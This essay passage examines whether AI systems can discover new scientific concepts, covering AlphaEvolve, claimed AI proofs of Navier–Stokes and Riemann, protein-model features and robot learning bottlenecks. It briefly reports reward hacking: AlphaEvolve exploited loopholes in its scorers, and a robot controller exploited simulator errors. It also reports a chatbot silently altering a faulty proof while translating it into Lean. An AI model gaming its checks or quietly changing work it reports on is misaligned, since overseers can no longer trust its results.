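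Much would depend on how many answers the model gave. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches this using the missing mass, the total probability of the things that a sample left out. The Good–Turing method estimates it from the share of items that appear exactly once. If 1,500 of 10,000 recorded facts appear only once, then about 15% of the next facts from the same source should be new. A discovery is a true statement that the training text lacks, so it has to come from this missing part. The paper places discoveries on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, but finds that the frontier also contains hallucinations.

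If a model draws 1% of its answers from the frontier, and the frontier holds 500 plausible errors for every discovery, then about one answer in 50,000 is a discovery. A researcher who reads them all and picks out relativity is using knowledge from after 1915. The model would deserve credit only if it selected the answer itself, by finding a contradiction that the theory resolves or by requesting a measurement that could prove the theory wrong. It can do this under the protocol with expert assistants, but not when someone else picks out its best replies to a prompt.

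A failure would be harder to interpret, because talkie is small by current standards. Even GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 15 times as much computing power to train. Levine and colleagues built a useful control, a "modern twin" with the same design and training compute but trained on text from the web. On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, though the two are similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap in overall performance. If the twin, which was probably trained on many accounts of relativity, cannot follow a derivation of the theory, then talkie's failure to invent something comparable is not evidence for or against the abstraction barrier.

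Human physicists are a second control. Thousands of them had access to the same journals as Einstein, and nearly all of them failed to make his discoveries. One model's failure therefore doesn't show that it is less capable than most physicists, and neither does the failure of a hundred copies if they all tend to make the same mistake. Old text is also biased. Popular Science notes that surviving text comes mainly from elites, and a scientific archive contains polished papers more often than the failed attempts and arguments from which a newcomer might learn how to do research.

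Failures would be more informative if they formed a pattern. Researchers could choose many discoveries, from small extensions to new theories, and train models with cut-offs one, five and twenty years before each. They could then measure how long before the historical date a model can make each discovery, and whether larger models can make it earlier. If larger models made more of the small discoveries but none that needed a new primitive, even though otherwise identical models trained on modern text mastered the same physics from textbooks, the abstraction barrier would become much more credible. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That should be enough to start with the small discoveries, but an archive that stops in 1906 would be considerably smaller.

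## What AI systems in use have added to mathematics and science

The models trained only on old text are small. Since 2025 researchers have applied far larger systems to open problems, and some of these systems have found things that nobody knew. In each case it matters whether the system found a new answer using existing concepts or introduced a concept that other people now use, and who chose the problem and recognised the result.

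### AlphaEvolve and the Erdős problems

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models rewrite computer programs, an automatic scorer runs each version, and the best versions go back to the models for further changes. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The reduction from 49 to 48 compounds when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into smaller blocks. For matrices with about a million rows, which take ten rounds of splitting, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

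Other mathematicians soon adapted the method to work without complex numbers. But people had defined the problem, the permitted operations and the score decades earlier, and the result is a better answer to their question.

Later in 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. It also exploited loopholes in the programs that scored its answers, much as Eurisko had in its wargame. AlphaEvolve produced new examples of Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry that mathematicians had already defined, and Tao used ideas from them to write his own proof about these sets.

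Work on the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how easily an existing solution can be mistaken for a new one. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of the problems, marks one "open" if he knows of no solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Google DeepMind researchers then tested a Gemini-based system more carefully on 700 problems marked open. Experts graded about 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but most of these answered a trivial reading of the question, and only 13 addressed what Erdős meant. Five of the 13 seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious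 plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without anyone noticing.

### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had produced, if it held up. The proof covers the case where a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows.

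OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people and machines divided the work. The researchers chose the problem after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the question, including both that a solution can blow up and that it cannot. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the solution to the related problem. They also passed the most useful findings from one group to another. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at a time and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI researchers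 put the cost in the millions of dollars.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have since rewritten the 166-page argument for human readers. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, describe the underlying flow, and Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, describe the corrections that make it work. In suitable units the equation is

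f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − Δu

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and f the outside force. Read from right to left, the equation makes part of the problem easy. Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed (while keeping the fluid's volume constant, as the problem requires) and calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which would be cheating. The difficulty is to find a flow for which the large terms cancel and the force stays smooth. The construction does this in four steps:

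1. **Start with a collapsing vortex.** Its radius is about λ, where λ² is the time left before the blow-up, and its speed grows like λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a small positive number below 1/200. When λ falls tenfold, the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The height shrinks a little more slowly than the radius, so the vortex becomes long and thin. The energy in the core is roughly speed² × volume, or λ^(1−3δ), which shrinks to zero.
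2. **Find what is missing.** The vortex does not satisfy the equation with a smooth force. In a ring around the core, the force it needs grows more than a thousandfold each time λ falls tenfold. This force has a special form, however. It is what would result if something carried momentum between the inner and outer layers of fluid.
3. **Add ripples to carry the momentum.** Suppose that a ripple moves fluid outwards at speed 4 cos φ and round the axis at speed 3 cos φ, where φ runs through the ripple's cycle. Each speed averages zero. But the momentum that the ripple carries outwards depends on their product, 12 cos² φ, which averages 6. The ripples therefore move momentum without any average flow of their own.
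4. **Repeat with smaller corrections.** The ripples cancel most of the unwanted force but introduce errors. Further rounds shrink these until the remaining force near the blow-up fades faster than any power of λ.

The third step makes the proof hard because ripples can transfer momentum only in some directions. Each ripple must also obey the equation, so the vortex first stretches and strengthens it, and then viscosity damps it. Lei and Ren describe two families of ripples with different directions. The transfer grows with the square of a ripple's strength, so it is never negative, and combining the two families can cover only the directions between them. The possible transfers form a cone, and the original vortex must be designed so that the transfer it lacks falls inside that cone.

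Later corrections don't have this limit. If a ripple's strength drops from 10 to 9.9, its square falls from 100 to 98.01. The change is −2 plus a leftover of only 0.01, so small adjustments can raise or lower the square.

### Whether the proof contains a new concept

Lei and Ren call the proof "a major advance" and trace its parts to earlier work. Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had used rapid oscillations to supply a missing transfer of momentum in other fluid problems. Other mathematicians had studied short waves riding on a larger flow, and one condition on the vortex is equivalent to an instability criterion that Sidney Leibovich and Keith Stewartson had found. Unlike the earlier work, this proof has the surrounding flow determine which ripples are available and when they grow and fade. The cone that represents this restriction is the best candidate for a new concept in the proof.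 On present evidence, it looks more like a new method built from familiar concepts, although the distinction between a new method and a new concept is not sharp.

Reuse by others would help settle the matter. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) cites the result, and OpenAI's own model helped its authors with the mathematics. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) examines whether older conditions for smooth flow are consistent with the result, and cites a paper by Duraiswami that rewrites an older exact solution in the construction's coordinates. These papers show that mathematicians have taken up the result, but so far the papers are about the same equations as the result itself. The cone would do better on Cao and Yang's test if it shortened proofs about other subjects, such as magnetic fields or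 the atmosphere.

Just before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted AI-assisted blow-up proofs for related equations. The proofs built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of who did what in one of these projects. Anthropic's model Claude identified the main parts of the earlier proof and reproduced it, and Claude and OpenAI's Codex kept track of the constants. The three mathematicians contributed the main ideas for adapting the argument. Claude's own first version was too complicated and followed the earlier proof more closely than theirs did.

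### What the computer checked

OpenAI also produced a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Later in September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) noted that the first two papers to respond had assumed the result without checking it, and described it as neither confirmed nor refuted. The Clay Institute had been more positive on 11 September, when it said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

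Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof and the written proof are different. They illustrate the danger with a school-level example. Someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation is wrong, since the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked a chatbot to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it used the right factors without saying so, and the computer accepted the resulting proof even though the original argument was wrong.

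One estimate in OpenAI's written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, while the corresponding estimate in the Lean version requires five. Another bound differs between the two versions in both its form and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean version establishes the theorem. The mismatch complicates the question of new concepts, because a reader who studies the written proof may not be studying the ideas that the computer verified.

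### The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a smaller result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The conjecture says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Anthropic said an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to supply one. This is the clearest statement from a leading mathematician that an AI had a new idea.

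The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and two mathematicians studied the result and take responsibility for explaining it. The idea that impressed Maynard therefore seems to have come from the model. An idea for a proof isn't necessarily a concept, though, until mathematicians use it elsewhere.

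On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, claimed a proof of the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times reported that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the checkers used several independent programs, so the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed faults. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team later cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

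Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler related problem. Its central trick uses a polynomial's repeated zeros to limit how many solutions an equation can have. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated 10 times at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody can differentiate a whole number such as 12. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute for differentiation, a long chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

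Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure that solving it required new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The substitute for differentiation might be one of these, but nobody can yet say, including Alpöge, who admits that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, but had wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that proof and understanding had become separate, and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

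A Lean proof has to spell out its definitions, so the code could already contain a useful new one. Because of the verifier gap, Lean would not identify it. Cutting the code from 17 million lines to 76,000 resembles DreamCoder's search for shared fragments, but Alpöge says the code is full of rubbish, and deleting rubbish also shortens a proof. Mathematicians would learn more from finding out which definitions survive in the short version and whether they simplify anything else.

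The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. In late November nobody outside the team could check it fully, because the team had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

### Hundreds of proofs and a finished programme

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The number is evidence of how quickly such a model can answer questions, but not of whether any manuscript contains a definition that the other 721 could use. Finding that out would take a great deal of reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a London meeting complained that laboratories were flooding the field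 with nearly unreadable papers.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced, among other results, that a model had proved the "existence" half of another Clay problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics are mathematically sound. Five physicists recruited by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

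According to Mint, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The proof is therefore a good example of what thousands of agents can do with a research programme that a person has already designed. For the other half of the problem, the mass gap, Witten sees no comparable starting point and guesses that a solution is far off. If a model did solve it soon, that would be much better evidence that AI can discover new concepts than completing another existing programme would be.

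### An enzyme system and the group that had studied it

In biology, it is often hard to establish who found what. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that they had been studying the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If so, people had already chosen the subject and recognised that it was interesting, and Claude's contribution is what it added to the findings they shared.

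Even on Anthropic's account, the discovery adds a member to a category, enzymes, that biologists had before Claude saw any data. They also had the tests that show whether a protein is an enzyme. Such a discovery can still be very valuable. Much of molecular biology consists of finding new enzymes, and some of them have changed the whole field.

### Features that no database names

Models trained on biological sequences offer a more direct way to look for new concepts, because their training data are mostly strings of letters representing DNA or amino acids. People chose which organisms to sequence, but the data contain no written explanations of what genes do.

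Elana Simon and James Zou examined ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. They then compared the parts of proteins that made each feature non-zero with labels in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain. In the best layer, 2,548 of about 10,000 features matched known concepts, such as binding sites, covering 143 concepts in all.

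The remaining features could represent something new, but most of them probably do not. A feature might respond to a real structure that the database lacks or to a mixture of two known structures, or it might be an accident of training. In one case, a feature for the Nudix box, a motif biologists already knew, also responded to a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labelled as having one. Other evidence supported the feature, which had revealed a gap in the database rather than a new concept.

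Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has a feature that responds to viral DNA in bacterial genomes. It also responds to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Databases list the two kinds of sequence separately, but the feature groups them by their shared viral origin. Biologists already knew of this connection, so they could recognise it in the model.

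Both teams checked their features by computer. Neither ran laboratory experiments to test what the features that matched no existing annotation represent. Researchers could do this by altering the part of a protein that activates such a feature, altering a similar part that does not, and seeing whether the protein's behaviour changes only in the first case. But they would first need to guess which behaviour to measure, and for a truly new feature there may be no obvious guess.

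A medical study came closer to this. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They built a simpler test from this finding and tried it on a separate group of patients. Fragment length was already a familiar measurement in cancer research, and this was a new use for it. That familiarity is probably why people could act on the finding so quickly.

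### Whether AI research ideas are new

A model can also propose a concept in words, as a human researcher does. In the largest early comparison of the two, first released in 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 experts to write research proposals on set topics and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. Another program rewrote both sets in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones the model had written. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI proposals 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8.

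The model's ideas had little variety, however. The researchers had it write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were not duplicates. A reviewer may find one of these ideas fresh but will notice the repetition after reading a thousand.

In a 2025 follow-up, the same team paid 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned proposals, each of which took more than 100 hours. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. The scores for AI ideas fell much more than those for human ideas, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's lead disappeared. Some of the apparent novelty had come from how the ideas were described. The sample was small and came from one field, and the models are now old, but the method is right because people can judge a new idea better once somebody has tried to use it.

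In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to look for the source of each idea. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. Reviewers who aren't looking for copying would probably have missed much of this. Automatic plagiarism checkers also miss much of it because the wording is new.

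In July 2026, Cao and Yang cited three analyses to support the claim that AI research ideas are narrow and mostly combine existing ones, in a pattern that differs from human ideas. But people also recombine ideas. Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million scientific papers in 2013 and found that the most influential ones mostly drew on conventional combinations of earlier work, with a few unusual combinations added. Recombination alone is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot cross the abstraction barrier. The narrowness is more worrying, because a search that keeps returning to the same 200 ideas is unlikely to find a new primitive.

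### Hidden training data, missing failures and slow recognition

None of the companies publishes the full training data of its leading models, so outsiders cannot rule out that a crucial step was in a preprint, a forum post or somebody's draft. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but at first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation, which outsiders cannot check, had excluded any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. A model with a clean cut-off date would avoid the problem, but none is large enough yet.

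The record also consists mostly of successes. OpenAI set its agents on every open Clay problem and several others, and they produced about 300 billion tokens, around 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The announcement describes one other success, the fluid problem without viscosity, but doesn't list what the agents tried and failed to do with the remaining tokens. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the solved problems were the ones that needed no new primitive, a pattern that would support the abstraction barrier.

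The evidence is also limited because the influence of a new idea, including a human one, can take decades to appear. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher, published a book that set out much of what mathematicians now call linear algebra, including an early form of the vector space. Hardly anyone read it, and the publisher eventually pulped most of the unsold copies. Mathematicians took up the ideas decades later, and first-year students now learn them. Collins would say that an idea like this needed a community before it could count as a concept. Anyone who had looked for Grassmann's influence three months after publication would have concluded that he had contributed nothing, and the Navier–Stokes proof was only about three months old at the start of December 2026.

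## How fast laboratories and robots learn from the physical world

OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours without having to wait for anything outside the computer. A biologist testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice has to wait for the mice to die, which usually takes two to three years. The severity of the embodied bottleneck depends on how much of this waiting comes from natural processes and how much comes from equipment, labour and rules, which people can change.

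| Process | Typical time | What nature fixes | What people could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the bacterium E. coli | About 20 minutes in ideal conditions | Nearly all of it | The choice of organism |
| Division of human cells in a dish | About a day | Nearly all of it | The choice of cell type |
| One mouse generation | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks of pregnancy, 6 to 8 weeks to maturity | Very little |
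| Late-stage clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | Time for the illness and side effects to appear | Recruitment, safety rules, paperwork |
| Fabrication of an advanced chip | 14 to 20 weeks | The duration of each heating, etching and coating step | Queues for machines, the number of steps |
| Large Hadron Collider, approval to first beam | 14 years | Almost nothing | Funding, manufacture, installation |

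The biological times are textbook values. The trial range comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the chip range from the Semiconductor Industry Association. The collider's dates (1994 and 2008) come from CERN, which built it.

Even natural speed limits are somewhat flexible. E. coli needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA but can divide in about 20, because it starts the next copy before finishing the last one. Each new cell inherits copies that are already under way. Researchers who need faster growth can also switch to Vibrio natriegens, a marine bacterium that divides in about 10 minutes. Neither overlapping DNA copying nor a faster-growing bacterium helps with questions about human ageing.

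Clinical trials combine all the causes of delay. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid vaccine on 27 July 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 137 days later. The trial needed about 160 infections for its final analysis. With some 44,000 volunteers and the virus spreading fast, it reached that number quickly, and would have reached it sooner with twice as many volunteers. But the volunteers received their two doses three weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of them, which adds up to about 80 days. Regulators could have chosen a shorter follow-up period, but two months of follow-up can't show what a vaccine does after a year, however many volunteers there are.

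The Large Hadron Collider, by contrast, can produce about a billion collisions a second, so physicists rarely have to wait for the physical process itself. But they waited 14 years for the machine, even though CERN already had the 27-kilometre tunnel.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Most laboratory work is still manual. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) gives an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument, of which manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. An automated centrifuge costs about $80,000, compared with about $2,000 for an ordinary one. Michelle Lee, who founded the robotics company Medra AI, therefore wants general-purpose robots to use the cheap instruments that laboratories already own.

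Some of the work needs very skilled hands. Before operating on a mouse's brain, a neuroscientist has to fix the anaesthetised animal's head in a frame, which can take a beginner half an hour. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that researchers are "not even close" to replicating human dexterity. Lee had talked of switching to humanoid robots within three years, but when pressed she estimated that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. This delay comes from labour and equipment rather than biology, so better robots could remove it.

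Robots already work fast where the steps are simple. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a catalyst. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, in which robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays, while software proposed a new recipe whenever one failed. A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. Its makers reported that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new.

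The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues disputed this in 2024, arguing that A-Lab had not made a single new material. A-Lab's team had used calculations that assumed a perfectly ordered crystal, with, say, two metals in alternating positions. The critics thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes the metals were more likely to be sharing those positions at random, which would make the product a known disordered compound. The two arrangements can give similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic analysis had not told them apart. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, answered that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The critics did not dispute the robots' speed, but A-Lab could make samples faster than its software could reliably identify them.

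### GPT-5 and the protein mixtures

In newer laboratories, a language model chooses the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, fuel, salts and the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. The ingredients interact, so even experts find it hard to predict what a change to the recipe will do.

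GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, enough for four copies each of 78 mixtures plus controls. A program rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots then dispensed the liquids, let them react for a planned 20 hours, and measured the glow of the product, a green fluorescent protein. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. People also changed the set-up along the way:

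| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated ingredients that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Nothing major |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 web access, analysis tools, fuller data and a rival team's paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
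| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Adopted a new scoring method |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six months, although the mixtures listed for each round add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which the rival team had published. The yield was 27% higher.

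Six rounds in six months is about 30 days per round. Six 20-hour reactions, run one after another, take five days, or less than 3% of the total, so the speed of the reactions was hardly a bottleneck in this experiment. The rest of the time went on dispensing, queues for machines, analysis, buying ingredients and fixing problems. With enough equipment and no interruptions, a laboratory could perhaps finish each round in two days and the whole project in 12 days.

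People prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and worked out why copies of the same mixture gave different results. They could not buy most of the enzymes that GPT-5 proposed. The largest improvement came in round 3, when they had changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of it was due to GPT-5. Before it received the rival paper, GPT-5 did show some chemical judgement by proposing several of the cheap ingredients, such as ribose, that were behind the rival team's record. But it was choosing ingredients and amounts within a kind of experiment that people had defined, and the resulting recipe is for one protein and might not work for others.

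The record came from small tubes that people tested by hand. The winning mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Of the six best mixtures, the cheapest one in tubes had the lowest yield in plates. The plates were therefore an imperfect substitute for the tubes, and people had to run the slower tube tests to find this out.

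### When more experiments at once save time

Ginkgo's robots could run many plates side by side because no mixture in a round depended on the result of another. One after another, the 480 reactions would have taken 400 days. The rounds themselves could not overlap in this way, since GPT-5 needed the results of one to design the next. If a laboratory has enough equipment, a project takes roughly

T = R × t

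where R is the number of rounds that depend on earlier results and t is the time per round. More robots can reduce t if experiments are queuing, but they do nothing to R.

A laboratory can try to get round this by running the follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. Running every branch at once takes 1,023 experiments (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) but only one round. With ten possible results per experiment, it takes more than a billion.

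Good predictions greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. If a model can predict each result with 90% accuracy, the laboratory can run only the predicted chain, all ten experiments at once. The nine predictions it relies on will all be right about 39% of the time. When one is wrong, the laboratory has to go back to that point. Intelligence can save physical time this way, but the method works best when experiments turn out as expected. New concepts tend to come from unexpected results, and a laboratory cannot prepare follow-up experiments for an idea that nobody has had yet.

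Sometimes a new method removes steps that had to happen one after another. To produce an inbred strain of mice, breeders mate brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations. At ten weeks per generation, this takes about four years, and having more cages doesn't shorten it. Combining several mutations in one mouse also used to require generations of crossing. In 2013 researchers showed that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could introduce several mutations into a single embryo. A mouse pregnancy still takes three weeks, but the experiment needs fewer of them in a row. An AI that invented methods like this would speed up biology more than one that only ran existing methods around the clock.

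### Why robots are short of experience

A robot practises in real time. If one attempt to pick up an object takes ten seconds, a single arm can make at most 8,640 attempts a day, and a faster processor will not add any. In practice the number is much lower, because someone has to put the objects back, fix faults and judge whether the attempt succeeded. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) mentions that Google's AutoRT project collected about 77,000 episodes with 53 robots over seven months. That is about seven per robot per day, though the robots did not all work throughout.

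Goldberg described the resulting shortage as a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing comparable to learn from. For example, a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 87,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. In November 2025 the company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, one of the largest collections anyone had announced, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That was about 31 years of experience, and collecting 100,000 years of it at that rate would take nearly 1,700 years.

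A million robots working day and night would gather 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks, but nobody will buy a million robots before they are useful. Goldberg proposes making robots useful first with conventional engineering, then collecting data while they work, as Waymo does with its self-driving taxis. In a debate in the same journal, some roboticists argued that enough data would solve the field's remaining problems, as it had largely done for language, while others thought robots would also need explicit models and engineering principles.

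The comparison with reading time is also rather loose. A second of camera images contains far more numbers than a second of reading, though most of them repeat those from the second before. And a robot may not need as much practice as a language model needs text. Luo and colleagues compare two methods for teaching a real robot to plug in a USB connector. The older one took about five hours to reach 100% success, and the newer one reached 99% in half an hour. The robot moved no faster with the newer method but learned more from each attempt, so better algorithms can ease the embodied bottleneck even when physical speeds don't change.

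### What simulation can replace

Researchers usually use simulation to give robots more experience. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once and trained a controller for rough ground in about 20 minutes, which then worked on a real robot. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. OpenAI kept varying the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the real world would look like one more variation. The real hand solved a fully scrambled cube in only about 20% of attempts.

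Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind suggests why walking transfers better than handling objects. He told Rogers, in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, that a robot that does backflips has to understand its own body, whereas one that cooks eggs has to "understand the world". Engineers know the robot's body in detail because they built it, but they don't have an accurate model of every egg, cloth and cable it might touch.

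A simulator that a network has learned from video or robot data carries a further risk, because a controller trained in it can exploit its mistakes. In PlayWorld, a robot's controller practised inside such a simulator, and at first its success on real tasks rose, by 65 percentage points in the best case. Luo and colleagues report that with prolonged practice the controller kept scoring higher in the simulator while it got worse in reality. Only real trials could reveal this decline. The controller was exploiting errors in a model of physics, much as Eurisko exploited loopholes in its wargame.

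Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, thinks substitutes for real robot data will matter less as models improve. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* considers simulation, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that record human movements. A model can transfer what it learns from a substitute only where the substitute resembles the robot's own experience. A more powerful model is better at distinguishing substitute data from the robot's own, so it may learn from them separately and transfer less. Developers can hide the differences, such as by editing human hands out of videos, but this also hides information the robot could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real data.

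Some of Levine's readers replied that everyone agrees real data are best, and that the open question is how much a robot needs. A tennis player can learn a great deal from drills before facing a strong opponent. Others expected simulators to improve until a model could no longer distinguish simulation from reality. According to Levine, many readers thought it was obvious whether he was right, but they were evenly split on the answer.

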